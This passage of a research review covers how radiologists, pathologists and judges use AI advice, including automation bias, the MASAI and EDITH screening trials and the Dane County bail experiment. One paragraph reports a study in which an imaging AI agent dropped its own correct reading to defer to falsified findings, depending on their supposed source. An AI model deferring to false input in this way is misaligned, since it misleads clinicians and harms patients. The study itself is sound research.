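The odds are the chance that a finding is present divided by the chance that it is absent. The strength of the evidence is how many times more likely the AI's prediction is when the finding is present than when it is absent. Someone who combined the two sources perfectly would have b = 1 and d = 1. The researchers estimated b at 0.26 and d at 0.88, so the radiologists gave the AI much too little weight.

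Suppose a radiologist puts the chance of a finding at 20%, or odds of 1 to 4, and the AI's evidence multiplies the odds by 4. The correct new estimate is 50%, but with the estimated weights, the radiologist would only go up to 30%.

Giving the AI too little weight would reduce its benefit but could not explain the harm, because a small step in the right direction is still an improvement. The other mistake was to treat the AI's prediction as independent of their own reading, although both came from the same X-ray. In an invented example, 10% of patients have the condition, and the AI gives a probability of 30% for an X-ray with a faint shadow. The radiologist has already seen the shadow and allowed for it. If the AI usually gives 60% for such shadows, then 30% is a reason to lower the estimate. A radiologist who treats the prediction as independent counts the shadow twice and raises the estimate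 instead, because 30% is more than 10%.

When the AI gave a probability between 20% and 60%, radiologists raised their estimates on average, although they should have lowered them. In 22.5% of readings, treating the AI's prediction as independent of the radiologist's own assessment would shift the estimate in the wrong direction, and seeing the prediction moved estimates about 4 percentage points further from the correct answer. In another 25.1%, a radiologist who made this mistake should still have become more accurate, and estimates moved about 10 points closer. In the remaining readings, they moved about 3 points further away, so the overall effect was close to zero.

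"Correct" here means agreement with five specialists, who may make some of the same mistakes as other radiologists. The AI was also an academic model from 2019. Predictions helped when they were confident and correct, and a newer model might make such predictions more often.

### Giving each scan to the software or the radiologist

Agarwal and colleagues argue that most scans should go either to the AI alone or to a radiologist alone, because radiologists made poor use of the AI's predictions. The AI would make a prediction for every scan. If its confidence was high, that prediction would be final. Otherwise, a radiologist would read the scan, usually without seeing the prediction.

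In one analysis, the best way to divide cases between radiologists and AI depended on the cost of missing a finding. The analysis covered airspace opacity, a cloudy area in the lung, and priced a radiologist's reading at $10. If a miss costs less than about $100, the AI should decide almost every case. If a miss is extremely costly, radiologists should read about half of the cases, mostly without AI. The division with the fewest costly errors would also save about $4.90 of radiologist time per patient compared with having radiologists read everything.

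The savings depend on treating one finding at a time. If a radiologist has to look at the same X-ray for something else, letting the AI decide on airspace opacity saves little. Radiologists would also learn that the cases sent to them were the difficult ones, which could change how they read, as a high prevalence of cancer did in Sweden. The argument also holds only while radiologists keep combining the evidence incorrectly. If they combined it correctly, many more scans should go to a radiologist with AI.

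### Who gains from AI

In *Heterogeneity and predictors of the effects of AI assistance on radiologists*, Yu, Moehring and colleagues (2024) looked for ways to identify the radiologists who benefit from AI, which could let a hospital give it only to them. They studied 140 of the radiologists in this experiment across 15 possible findings. Years of experience did not predict who gained, nor did chest specialization, previous use of AI or accuracy without it.

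Studies can easily overstate how much weaker radiologists gain from AI. A radiologist who has an unlucky run of unaided cases looks weak, and will probably do better on the next cases even if the AI adds nothing. Yu and colleagues avoided this problem by measuring skill on some patients and the gain from AI on others. When they used the same patients for both, weaker radiologists falsely appeared to gain much more.

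The quality of the prediction mattered more. When the AI's prediction was within 20 percentage points of the specialists' estimate, it reduced the radiologists' error by 0.7 points on average. When it was more than 80 points off, the radiologists' error rose by 17 points, but such predictions were very rare.

Martin (2026), in *Revisiting the ABCs of Working with AI*, has since analysed all 227 radiologists and partly revised this picture. Martin also measured calibration, or how closely radiologists' average confidence matched their accuracy. Among equally accurate radiologists, the better calibrated gained more from AI, and among equally well-calibrated ones, the less accurate gained more. A typical difference in either trait was associated with a difference of 0.5 to 0.7 percentage points in the gain. This is small, but about as large as the average gain, which was 0.5 points (from 90.1%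 to 90.6%). Neither link was statistically significant when Martin looked only at 140 radiologists meant to match Yu and colleagues' sample.

The wrong-advice tests, where experience protected people, measured only how much radiologists lose from bad advice, so they need not conflict with these results. The beginners in the aneurysm study gained the most from correct marks and lost the most from false ones. If this is common, experience can predict how strongly software influences a radiologist but not whether it helps them overall.

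### Newer software and language models

So far, the newer experiments support the finding that wrong advice misleads experts, but they suggest that some earlier figures exaggerate the effect. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) tested a large image model with eight pathologists, who diagnose disease from tissue samples. They gave 5,264 diagnoses with the model's help, and the model was wrong in 120 of those cases. The pathologists gave the same wrong answer 93 times, but in 81 of those cases they had also been wrong without the model, so only 12 answers changed from right to wrong. Counting all 93 as automation bias would therefore overstate it. The model's help also corrected 477 wrong answers.

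Even so, the pathologists switched to the model's error in at least 31% of the cases they had got right alone. They switched in 12 cases and avoided the model's wrong answer in 27, so they could have got at most 39 of the 120 right alone.

In another experiment, *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), trained pathology experts relied more on the AI's advice under time pressure, while professional experience seemed to reduce their reliance.

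*Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* (2026) reports another experiment, in which AI served as the first of two readers. When the first reading was wrong, the odds of a correct final decision were about twice as high if the reading came from an AI as if it came from a person. Second readers were therefore more willing to overrule AI than to overrule a colleague. They also dismissed a few cancers that the AI had correctly flagged. Overall accuracy was lower with AI as the first reader (80.8%, against 85.0% with a person) because the AI raised more false alarms.

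Radiologists can come to rely more on AI without changing their answers. *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence* (2026) reports the reasons trainee radiologists gave for revising a rating after seeing AI output. They gave various reasons for changing the category, including that the AI had pointed out something they had overlooked, but when they changed only their confidence, the main reason was that they trusted the AI more than themselves.

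There is much less evidence on language models. In *The virtual reference radiologist* (2024), radiologists diagnosed cases alone and then with a language model's help in May and June 2023. Their top three diagnoses included the right one in 75.4% of readings alone and 78.3% with help, not a significant difference. Current models are far more capable, so this result is weak evidence of how much they would help radiologists now. The research Sánchez reviewed included only one randomized trial of open-ended diagnosis, which used written cases, not scans. Physicians with access to GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, scored 76%, those without it scored 74%, and the model alone scored 92%. In another trial, wrong advice from a model misled even physicians who had been trained in AI literacy.

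False information can also sway models that read images. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* gave an AI agent false findings after it had stated its own reading of an image, and found that the agent's tendency to defer to them depended on their supposed source. If a radiologist and such an agent discuss a scan, either could persuade the other to abandon a correct answer.

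### How the same radiologist can make both errors

The figures from Dratsch and colleagues contain under-reliance as well as automation bias. Even with the correct category on the screen, radiologists chose a different one about a fifth of the time. The suggestions were right for 70% of the 40 test mammograms, so the inexperienced group's overall accuracy was

0.7 × 79.7% + 0.3 × 19.8% = 62%.

That is 8 percentage points below what they would have achieved by copying every suggestion, wrong ones included.

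The equation for combining evidence shows how one habit can cause both errors. Suppose that a radiologist treats a finding as present when its probability is above 50%, and gives the AI and their own reading the weights that Agarwal and colleagues estimated. In both of the following invented cases, the finding is really there:

- The radiologist's own estimate is 55%. The AI wrongly gives evidence against the finding that should divide the odds by 20. The estimate falls to 35%, and the radiologist drops a correct diagnosis.
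- The radiologist's own estimate is 10%. The AI rightly gives evidence for the finding that should multiply the odds by 20. The estimate should rise to 69% but reaches only 24%, and the radiologist keeps a wrong diagnosis.

A radiologist who gives the AI too little weight can therefore still follow its errors in close cases. Telling radiologists to trust the AI less would help in the case that starts at 55% but make the one that starts at 10% worse. Telling them to trust it more would do the opposite.

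The cases a study counts also affect which error it finds. If researchers look only at cases where the software is wrong, they can find automation bias but not under-reliance. They will also attribute automation bias to some readers who used the software sensibly. In the case that starts at 55%, a reader who weighed the evidence perfectly would also have gone down to 6% and missed the finding. Sensible use is a weaker explanation for the British screening readers' misses, because they had found 71% of the cancers in question when they read the same mammograms without the software.

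## Randomized trials in a bail court and in breast screening

Two large field trials have tested software on real defendants and patients, one in the bail court of Dane County, Wisconsin, and the other, called MASAI (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence), in Sweden's breast screening programme. The Wisconsin tool changed some bail decisions but had no measurable effect on crime, missed court dates or time in jail. In Sweden, radiologists using the software found more cancers with far fewer mammogram readings.

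| | Dane County | MASAI |
|---|---|---|
| Period of random assignment | Mid-2017 to the end of 2019 | April 2021 to December 2022 |
| Group with software | First hearings in which the commissioner received the PSA's scores and recommendation | Women whose mammograms the software scored, sorted and marked |
| Comparison group | First hearings without the printout | Women whose mammograms two radiologists read without AI |
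| Size | 1,891 cases in the main published analysis, about 40% of the total | 105,915 women |
| Who decided | Nearly always the same commissioner | Radiologists at four sites |
| What else differed between the groups | How staff chose the level of supervision after release | How many radiologists read each exam |

### How the commissioner used the printout

Greiner, Halen and colleagues (2020) describe the hearings in *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF System*. Court staff prepared the PSA report and, in even-numbered cases, gave copies to the commissioner, the prosecutor and the defence lawyer. According to The Practice's *Judging from Empirical Research* (2017), the software automatically held back the reports for odd-numbered cases, so nobody in the courtroom could choose which cases got one. The commissioner often asked the lawyers why they wanted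 something different from the report's recommendation, although they had usually received the report only a few minutes earlier. Each hearing lasted 3 to 7 minutes, and an afternoon session covered 20 to 40 people.

One commissioner, Jason Hanson, conducted the vast majority of the hearings. He told the researchers he looked first at the score for missing court and at any missed dates in the past two years. He then checked for a pending charge, which the prosecutor did not always know about, and looked at the score for new arrests. He paid little attention to the violence flag, which he thought too coarse. He gave less weight to the recommendation because he suspected it came from a hurried local debate about community standards rather than from evidence.

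The trial therefore tested the scores and criminal history at least as much as the recommendation. When Hanson released someone for whom the tool had recommended cash bail, he may have read the scores carefully and barely looked at the recommendation.

Hanson believed the PSA improved his decisions and called it "the best tool I have". When a researcher asked him in December 2019 how he would react if the PSA had no effect on missed court dates, crime or time in jail, he said he would be astonished.

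### How the advice changed bail decisions

Ben-Michael and colleagues compared the commissioner's decisions with the tool's recommendations, including those he never saw.

| Tool's recommendation | Decision | Without printout (943 cases) | With printout (948 cases) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signature bond | Signature bond | 54.1% | 57.3% |
| Signature bond | Cash bail | 9.4% | 7.4% |
| Cash bail | Signature bond | 20.7% | 17.1% |
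| Cash bail | Cash bail | 15.8% | 18.2% |

The commissioner's decisions differed from the tool's recommendation in 30.1% of cases without the printout and 24.5% with it. Agreement rose by 5.6 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 4 points. About 70% of the overrides made with the printout were lenient, meaning the commissioner set a signature bond when the tool recommended cash bail.

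The commissioner made the same decision as the tool in about 70% of the cases where he had not seen its recommendation, so most of the agreement did not come from the advice. This is not surprising, since Hanson said the tool used most of the factors he considered important. A study without a comparison group would have found 75% agreement and could easily have greatly overstated the tool's influence.

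The printout also changed who got cash bail more than how many people got it. The commissioner set cash bail in 25.2% of cases without the printout and 25.6% with it. When the tool recommended cash bail, he set it 43% of the time without the printout and 52% of the time with it. When the tool recommended a signature bond, he was slightly less likely to set cash bail with the printout than without it.

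The final report by Griffin and colleagues, from January 2024, covers the whole trial and shows changes in the same direction. Among defendants with a new-arrest score of 5, the second highest, the share given a signature bond was 58% without the printout and 45% with it. Bail of $500 or less accounted for most of the 13-point difference, rising from 19% to 30%, while higher bail barely changed, from 23% to 25%.

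Greiner and colleagues had earlier found that, in the first year's cases, the type and amount of bail varied less when the commissioner had the printout. This effect was stronger than the shift towards the recommendations. More uniform bail may be fairer even if it prevents no crime, although the final report found no change in its measures of racial fairness.

### Why defendants' outcomes did not change

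In the final results, 28% of defendants in the group with printouts were arrested for or charged with a new crime before their case ended, compared with 27% in the other group. Griffin and colleagues also found no significant difference in missed court dates, new violent crime or days in jail. Ben-Michael and colleagues found no significant change in the commissioner's error rate for any of the three kinds of misconduct. The result was similar for white and non-white defendants and for men and women. It was also similar whether the tool recommended cash bail or a signature bond, so there was no sign that the printout helped him choose which recommendations to override.

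Griffin and colleagues offer two explanations as their best guesses. One is that the PSA predicted poorly in Dane County, where people with high and low scores missed court at similar rates. If a score of 5 is a poor guide to a person's risk, setting bail for more people with that score will not reach many more of those who would offend.

The other explanation is that bail rarely changes what people do. Griffin and colleagues estimate that only about 5% of defendants would misbehave with a signature bond but not with, for example, low cash bail. The other 95% would either misbehave in both cases or in neither. At a score of 5, the printout moved about 13 of every 100 people from a signature bond to cash bail. If 5% of those 13 changed their behaviour, the printout would prevent

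13 × 0.05 = 0.65

offences or missed court dates per 100 people. The trial could not have detected such a small effect, and even a perfect prediction tool could not have prevented much more crime through bail.

This does not explain why time in jail stayed the same, because cash bail can keep people in jail whether or not it deters them. Jail time more likely stayed the same because overall use of cash bail hardly changed and many people newly given it got low amounts, which some could presumably pay. A better tool could still have reduced jail time by identifying harmless people who did not need bail.

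The experiment may also have understated the printout's effect. Hanson thought he got better at guessing the scores in cases without a printout as he grew familiar with the PSA.

The printout could also have affected defendants through their supervision after release, which would violate the assumption in Ben-Michael and colleagues' method that it affected them only through bail decisions. Commissioners rarely specified how closely staff should supervise a released person. Staff applied the tool's recommended supervision level in cases with a printout and used their own judgment in the others. This difference could have hidden an effect of the bail decisions only if it pushed outcomes in the opposite direction, which is possible but seems unlikely.

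Other courts can learn only a limited amount from the trial, mainly because it involved essentially one commissioner. With thousands of defendants, it gives a fairly good estimate of how the printout affected that commissioner, but another judge might follow the recommendations closely or ignore the whole page.

### Why the tool alone did worse

The tool recommended cash bail in 36% of the 1,891 cases, while the commissioner set it in about 25%. Ben-Michael and colleagues found that following every recommendation would have produced more false positives (needless cash bail) for all three outcomes, especially among non-white defendants. For new violent arrests, the tool's overall error rate was clearly higher than the commissioner's.

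That last result was nearly unavoidable because the tool recommends bail so often. About 5% of defendants had a new violent arrest. Suppose that 5 of every 100 defendants would have one if released, and that all 5 are among the 36 for whom the tool recommends bail. The tool still makes 31 errors, all of them false positives. If the commissioner sets bail for 25 people and misses all 5, the result is 25 false positives and 5 false negatives, or 30 errors, one fewer than the tool. The comparison is therefore mainly evidence against Dane County's strict decision table. A more lenient table using the same scores might have done better.

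The answer also depends on how bad each kind of error is. For missed court dates, the commissioner was clearly better than the tool only if needless bail is at least 1.63 times as bad as releasing someone who misses court. For violent arrests, the commissioner was better even if needless bail is only 0.35 times as bad as releasing someone who is then arrested for violence. Ben-Michael and colleagues tried weights from 0.01 to 100 and found none at which the tool alone was clearly better.

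They also gave the same facts about each defendant to Llama 3, an open language model from 2024, and asked it to choose between release and cash bail. It too was harsher than the commissioner and made more errors. Current models are much more capable, but their choices would still depend on how they weighed needless bail against crime, which the prompt did not specify.

Showing the printout only in selected cases offered little improvement. For new arrests, the best rule the researchers found was to show it only when the scores were fairly high and the violence flag was raised. They estimated that this would reduce the error rate by about one percentage point compared with never showing it. These figures come from interim data, and Ben-Michael and colleagues present them as an illustration of their method, not as the trial's final results.

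### Trials in other courts

Trials elsewhere could have shown whether other judges respond differently, but politics cut one short in Iowa. Courts there began using the PSA in 2018, and the Harvard researchers who ran the Dane County trial planned to study it. Iowa Public Radio's *Pretrial Risk Assessments Continue; Research Effort Cut Short* (2018) reports that the state legislature voted that May to end the programme immediately. One lawmaker worried that the tool would free people accused of serious crimes and complained that legislators could not see how it worked. The governor vetoed the immediate end but set a deadline of December 31.

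The researchers needed four years of data, including two years of random assignment, so the project shrank to a short evaluation. No results from Iowa appear to be public. In their 2024 report, Griffin and colleagues said they were running randomized studies elsewhere and would later send Dane County the combined results.

### What MASAI changed in breast screening

In MASAI, AI software first scored every mammogram in the intervention group. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* explains that exams with a low or intermediate score went to one radiologist, while those with a high score went to two. The software also marked suspicious areas for the radiologists. The comparison group had ordinary double reading without AI.

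About 90% of the exams in the AI group were each read by just one radiologist, according to *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening*. This accounts for nearly all of the trial's 44% reduction in reading. If two radiologists read every exam, 100 exams require 200 readings. If 90 are read once and 10 are read twice, the total is 110, or 45% fewer.

*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the full results after two years of follow-up. The table also includes the counts from ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026).

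| | With AI | Double reading without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Healthy women correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Sensitivity here is the number of cancers found at screening divided by that number plus the interval cancers. With AI, it is

338 / (338 + 82) = 80.5%.

The higher sensitivity was statistically significant, and it did not come from simply recalling more healthy women.

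Interval cancers were 12% less common with AI, at 1.55 per 1,000 women instead of 1.76. However, the 95% confidence interval runs from 35% fewer to 18% more, so the difference could easily be due to chance. Gommers and colleagues designed the trial to test whether they could rule out a rise of 20% or more in interval cancers, and they narrowly did. This is good evidence that radiologists can do much less reading without missing many more cancers. The evidence that AI prevents interval cancers is weak, although ecancer presents the 12% reduction as established. At these rates, a trial would need more than a million women to have an 80% chance of detecting a true fall of 12%.

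There were also fewer large interval cancers with AI (38, against 48) and fewer with aggressive subtypes (43, against 59). This is encouraging because these are the most important cancers to find early, but with numbers this small, even the larger difference could be due to chance.

### Where the extra cancers came from

Random assignment should have made the two groups alike, but doctors diagnosed 420 cancers in the AI group and 355 in the other, including interval cancers, which appeared after screening. Radiologists with AI found 76 more cancers at screening, but the AI group had only 11 fewer interval cancers, which leaves 65 extra cancers to be explained.

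Some of the gap may be chance. The hopeful explanation for the rest is that AI helped radiologists find cancers that would otherwise have appeared at the next screening round or later. If so, the comparison group has similar undetected cancers, and its true sensitivity is lower than 73.8%. If it has 65 such cancers, its sensitivity is 262 out of 420, or 62%.

The less hopeful explanation is overdiagnosis, meaning that some of the extra cancers would never have caused harm. If that were true of all 65, excluding them would leave 355 cancers in the AI group, 273 of them found at screening. Sensitivity would then be 77%, only 3 percentage points above the comparison group.

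An expert panel in *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* (2026) favours the hopeful explanation, that AI found cancers early. It notes that most of the extra cancers were small and invasive and had not spread to the lymph nodes. Invasive cancers are more likely to become dangerous than those still confined to the milk ducts. But a small cancer that has not spread could also be growing very slowly, so these features are not conclusive. The next screening round should provide better evidence. If AI did find cancers early, radiologists should then find fewer new ones in the AI group than in the other group.

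### Why advice alone cannot get the credit

MASAI compared two ways of running a screening programme that differed in several respects. In the AI group, one radiologist instead of two read most women's exams, and that radiologist could see the software's marks. The sorting also put many of the cancers into a small group of exams, and the Swedish prevalence study suggests that radiologists flag more exams when cancer is common. The AI group's better results could come from the marks, the sorting or both.

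A trial would need four groups to separate these effects: ordinary double reading, double reading with marks, sorting without marks, and sorting with marks. Comparing the first two would show how much radiologists gain from the marks. A hospital deciding whether to buy the whole system may not need to know this, but one that wants to keep two readers and add only the marks cannot assume it would get the same benefit as from the whole system.

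Two studies without random assignment give some evidence of how AI helps. In Korea, where one radiologist normally reads each exam, the AI-STREAM study found that radiologists detected 13.8% more cancers with AI support, with no significant change in recalls. The number of readers stayed the same, so this is closer to a test of advice. In the Swedish study ScreenTrustCAD, radiologists did their first reading without seeing the AI's results, so its advice could not have influenced that reading. One radiologist plus AI found at least about as many cancers as two radiologists. AI can therefore help by adding an independent opinion, even without advising radiologists as they read.

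MASAI also does not show how often radiologists accepted a wrong answer from the software. In the experiment by Taib and colleagues, experienced British readers found far fewer of the cancers that software had missed. If this happened often in MASAI, some of those missed cancers should have appeared as interval cancers, particularly among women whose low scores meant that only one radiologist read their exams. But the AI group had no more interval cancers than the other group. Automation bias may still have harmed individual women, but any such harm was probably small compared with the benefits or offset by them.

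The radiologists in MASAI were moderately to highly experienced, and all used the same AI system and the same type of mammography machine. According to ecancer, the results may not apply to less experienced readers. False marks misled the beginners in the aneurysm experiment much more easily than they misled experienced radiologists.

The software in MASAI could also improve outcomes more directly than the PSA could. If a mark leads a radiologist to recall a woman with cancer, the follow-up tests will usually find the cancer. Bail that a commissioner sets because of a PSA score prevents a crime only if it keeps the person in jail or changes their behaviour.

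### Other randomized imaging trials

MASAI is still unusual because it randomly assigned women. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* (2026) compares eight studies of cancer detection with and without AI in the reading process. It puts two of them, ScreenTrustCAD and AI-STREAM, in its strongest group along with MASAI, though neither randomly assigned women. Combining the three gives 13% more cancers detected with AI, with a confidence interval from 17% fewer to 55% more. The review advises against using that average because the studies tested different uses of AI. AI replaced a reader in one, supported a single reader in another, and did both to some extent in MASAI.

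Outside breast screening, Sánchez finds the strongest randomized evidence of benefit in colonoscopy, where software marks possible growths while a doctor examines the bowel with a camera. The doctor can immediately look again and remove a suspicious growth for testing. As in mammography, the software helps a person notice something in an image, and if that person accepts the alert, a check follows directly.

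Early results can also change as a trial grows. Sánchez reports that in MASAI's first safety analysis, of about 80,000 women, detection rates were 6.1 per 1,000 with AI and 5.1 without it, a difference that was not quite significant. With all the women included, the rates were 6.4 and 5.0, and the difference was clear.

### Britain's EDITH trial

A much larger trial, EDITH (Early Detection using Information Technology in Health), is now under way in Britain. The Cancer Letter's *NHS launches world’s largest AI-assisted breast cancer screening trial* (2026) reported on December 4 that the National Health Service had begun recruiting and would invite nearly 700,000 women. The trial's registry entry, ISRCTN's *Artificial intelligence to help healthcare professionals detect cancer* (2025), gives a target of 660,000 participants.

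According to the University of Warwick's *EDITH Participant Information Sheet* (2026), women's mammograms are randomly assigned to be read either by two experts without AI or by at least one expert with AI. The women don't know which group they are in, but they can ask the screening centre not to use AI on their images. When a centre joins, there may be a short period when two experts read the exams as usual and the AI also analyses them.

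Zhang (2026), in *英国启动大规模AI辅助乳腺癌筛查试验* for the Chinese news agency Xinhua, reports that EDITH started in Cambridgeshire and will extend to 30 sites. CNA's *England launches world's largest AI-aided breast cancer screening trial* (2026) reports that it will cost £10 million and last three years. The trial started later than planned, as BBC's *Major breast cancer screening AI trial to begin* had reported when the government announced it in early 2025 that testing would begin that April, with five AI products. If EDITH still uses several products, it could help show whether MASAI's results depended on one company's software.

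Because of its size, EDITH should also give a better estimate of any effect on interval cancers. If these cancers were as common as in MASAI, a trial of 660,000 women would have an 80% chance of detecting a true fall of about 16%. EDITH may be able to detect a smaller effect, because British women usually wait three years between screens, which gives interval cancers more time to appear.

Like MASAI, EDITH will have difficulty separating the effect of the AI's advice from the effect of staffing, because the AI group may have one reader while the comparison group has two. Staffing is a large part of why the trial matters to the health service. Zhang reports that some exams may need only one radiologist in future if AI-supported reading proves as safe and effective as current practice. The Royal College of Radiologists' *'Real potential but not a quick fix'* welcomes the start of recruitment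 but warns that the trial will not meet the immediate need for more radiologists.

### What a police trial would require

The face-matching experiments randomized photographs or labels, not police investigations. A police force could run a field trial, for example by showing reviewers the software's similarity scores only in searches with even case numbers. It is unclear whether any force has done this.

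The result would be harder to measure than in court or in screening, because police often never learn whether a reviewer was right. Random assignment makes the two groups of searches comparable, but it does not solve this problem.

A force could avoid part of this problem by mixing test searches with known answers into the reviewers' normal work, much as White and colleagues placed old photographs of applicants in passport lists. If the reviewers could not recognise the tests, their answers would show how the scores affected false positives and misses. The tests would not show what investigators do after a reviewer names somebody, so the force would also have to follow real cases to see whether officers looked for other evidence before making an arrest.

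## What court records show about judges and risk scores

The Wisconsin trial tested essentially one commissioner. Court records cover many more judges. In some cities, a duty rota determines which judge hears a case, so strict and lenient judges see similar defendants, and the records allow comparisons nearly as good as a trial's.

### The simulation that raised expectations

In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2018), Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues used court records from New York City to estimate how much better a computer could choose whom to jail than judges did. According to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi's summary, following the computer's ranking could have cut "crime" (here mostly missed court dates) by up to 24.7% without jailing more people, or cut jailing by up to 41.9% without increasing crime.

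The researchers first trained a machine-learning model on released defendants, whose behaviour was on record. They then used differences in how lenient judges were to get around the selective labels problem. In an invented example, a lenient judge releases 900 of 1,000 defendants, and 135 of them miss court. A stricter judge with a similar 1,000 releases 800, and 116 miss court. The model then picks the 100 riskiest of the lenient judge's 900 released defendants to jail. The court already knows which of the 900 missed court. If 45 of those 100 did, the remaining 800 include 90 who did, 22% fewer than the stricter judge's 116.

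This comparison can't cover people whom even the most lenient judges jailed. Kleinberg and colleagues had to assume outcomes for these people, trying several assumptions about how much riskier they were than their records suggested.

The results also show where judges went wrong. New York's judges released defendants with a predicted risk of 75% nearly as often as those with a risk of 48%. Stricter judges jailed more people from across the whole range of risk, not just more of the riskiest. Judges tended to release high-risk people whose current charge was minor and to treat low-risk people as dangerous when the charge was serious. A model trained only to copy the judges' decisions did better than the judges, presumably because it applied their habits more consistently.

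These figures compare judges with the model alone. No judge saw the model's predictions, so the simulation could not show what judges would have done with them.

### Testing judges one at a time

A judge who disagrees with the model may have information or priorities that the records don't show. In *Identifying Prediction Mistakes in Observational Data*, Rambachan (2022) points out that Kleinberg and colleagues pooled all the judges, so they had to assume that judges share the same priorities, apply them equally to every kind of defendant and have equally good private information.

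Rambachan's own test drops those assumptions. If a judge predicts risk accurately, using the file and anything learned in the courtroom, and jails everyone above any given level of risk, the people released from one group should not be riskier, on average, than the people jailed from another. Suppose that among defendants of the same race and age group, a judge releases some people from the riskiest tenth, and 40% of them miss court. The same judge jails some people from the safest tenth, of whom at most 25% would have missed court. That upper limit comes from more lenient judges, who release some of the people this judge would jail. Neither the judge's strictness nor anything learned in the courtroom can justify both choices.

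Rambachan and Ludwig (2024), in *Empirical Analysis of Prediction Mistakes in New York City Pretrial Data*, applied the test to the 25 busiest judges, who had decided 243,118 cases between 2008 and 2013. Twelve failed. Running many tests produces some failures by chance, and after a correction for this, five of the 25 still failed. The estimate that at least 20% of judges make systematic errors comes from this result. It is a minimum because a judge can pass the test and still predict badly. When the researchers counted new arrests as well as missed court dates, the minimum rose to 64%.

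The largest errors all involved defendants in the safest or riskiest fifth, and most involved Black defendants. Every judge passed the test for defendants in the middle. Judges reacted too little to the difference between very safe and very risky people, as Kleinberg and colleagues had also found.

The test can still count a judge's preference as an error. Parents of small children might miss court more often than other people, and a judge might also be more reluctant to jail them. The judge would then be releasing riskier people on purpose, but could fail the test because the records don't include whether defendants have children.

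Rambachan also simulated replacing the judges who failed. When an algorithm decided only the cases of the safest and riskiest defendants, the results were never worse than the judges' own and were up to 20% better, on a scale that combines missed court dates and detention. When it decided all their cases, the results could be up to 25% worse, depending on how much weight the scale gave to detention. New York changed its bail laws in 2019, so the figures may not describe its judges today.

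### How judges with scores compare with the tool

Judges in a large mid-Atlantic city see risk scores but often override the recommendations based on them. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) covers 37,855 cases that 62 judges decided there from October 2016 to March 2020. The city built its own tool, which gives each defendant one score from 1 to 6 for the risk of missing court and another for the risk of a new arrest. It recommends detention only for people who score 6 for new arrests, about 16% of defendants. Judges overrode 54% of the recommendations to detain and 12% of the recommendations to release, or 18% overall.

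A lenient judge may override the tool merely because its threshold is too strict for that judge's taste. To separate taste from skill, Angelova and colleagues compared each judge with the tool at the judge's own release rate. If a judge released 80% of defendants, they asked how many would have misbehaved if the court had released the 80% with the lowest scores. Misbehaving meant missing court or being arrested again. The measure for each judge is

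difference = misconduct rate among people the judge released − misconduct rate among the same number of people chosen by the tool.

A judge who agreed with the tool's ranking but preferred a different threshold would get a difference of zero. A positive difference means the judge's overrides made things worse.

Calculating the second rate requires knowing how often people whom judges jailed would have committed misconduct if released, which Angelova and colleagues estimated by extrapolation. For a given score cut-off, they plotted each judge's release rate among people at or below the cut-off against the misconduct rate of those released. They drew a straight line through the 62 points and read off the misconduct rate where the line reached 100% released. That rate was 13.8% among people the tool recommended releasing and 14.7% among all defendants. They repeated this at many cut-offs to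 estimate the tool's misconduct rate at every release rate the judges used.

On average, defendants released by the judges had a misconduct rate 2.4 percentage points higher than those the tool would have released. About 90% of the judges (with a standard error of 6 points) did worse than the tool, and 10% did better. The differences were not just luck, since a judge who did 1 point worse than the tool in the first half of their cases did about 0.7 points worse in the second half. Angelova and colleagues report the same split between judges in the later journal version.

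The researchers also estimated that 69% of the judges did worse than if they had picked people to release at random, but this is much less certain, with a standard error of 14 points. Judges released 83% of defendants, and 15.9% of those released misbehaved. If judges had released everybody, an estimated 14.7% would have misbehaved, which implies that only about 9% of the jailed defendants would have. But the 14.7% has a margin of error of about 2 points. If the true figure were 16.7%, about 21% of the jailed defendants would have misbehaved, and judges as a group would have been doing better than chance.

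The comparison with the tool is more robust. It gave similar results when the researchers counted only missed court dates, only new arrests or only violent arrests, and when they weighted each kind of misconduct by its cost to society. A more advanced machine-learning model outperformed 95% of the judges.

Every judge in the study had the risk scores, so the study compares judges who had the scores with the scores alone. It cannot show whether having the scores improved the judges' decisions.

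### What set the better judges apart

Judges who did well overrode the tool about as often as the others, and at the same scores. Both groups gave similar weight to the facts the tool uses, such as criminal history, but they differed in how they handled information the tool did not have.

Most of that information was in the printed report, because judges in this city usually decided before the hearing, which took under five minutes by video link. The report listed the defendant's address and telephone number, a detailed description of the charge, and any warning from the pretrial services officer who prepared it. Weaker judges were more reluctant than better judges to release people who had no telephone or lived in another state, although neither fact predicted misconduct well. They were also more willing to release people accused of violence against an adult or flagged by an officer's warning,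 both of which predicted misconduct.

Weaker judges also set cash bail about 10 percentage points more often than better judges did for people with the same score, and their results were particularly poor when they did. To set an amount that keeps a risky person in jail and lets a safe one out, a judge needs a good guess about what each can pay, and the report contained no financial information. The better judges more often ordered supervision or treatment for drug and alcohol problems.

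Weaker judges also overreacted to shocking cases. After they heard the case of someone arrested for a homicide or another serious violent crime while on release, their release rate fell by 5.6 percentage points over the next four shifts, while the better judges' rate did not detectably change. Such a case was almost no evidence about the next defendants, and usually a different judge had released the person arrested. The tool had recommended releasing most of the people the weaker judges jailed. Across all judges, release rates fell by 10 points for non-white defendants and hardly at all for white ones.

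A judge's experience, sex, race and political party did not predict performance. The only trait that did was a past in law enforcement. Former police officers were about 25 points less likely to be among the better judges. An analysis of New York City in Inquest, an online magazine about incarceration, also links a law enforcement background to strictness, though a strict judge can still predict well. It estimates that replacing one judge from law enforcement with one who had worked in neither law enforcement nor legal services would mean about 65 fewer people detained over ten years.

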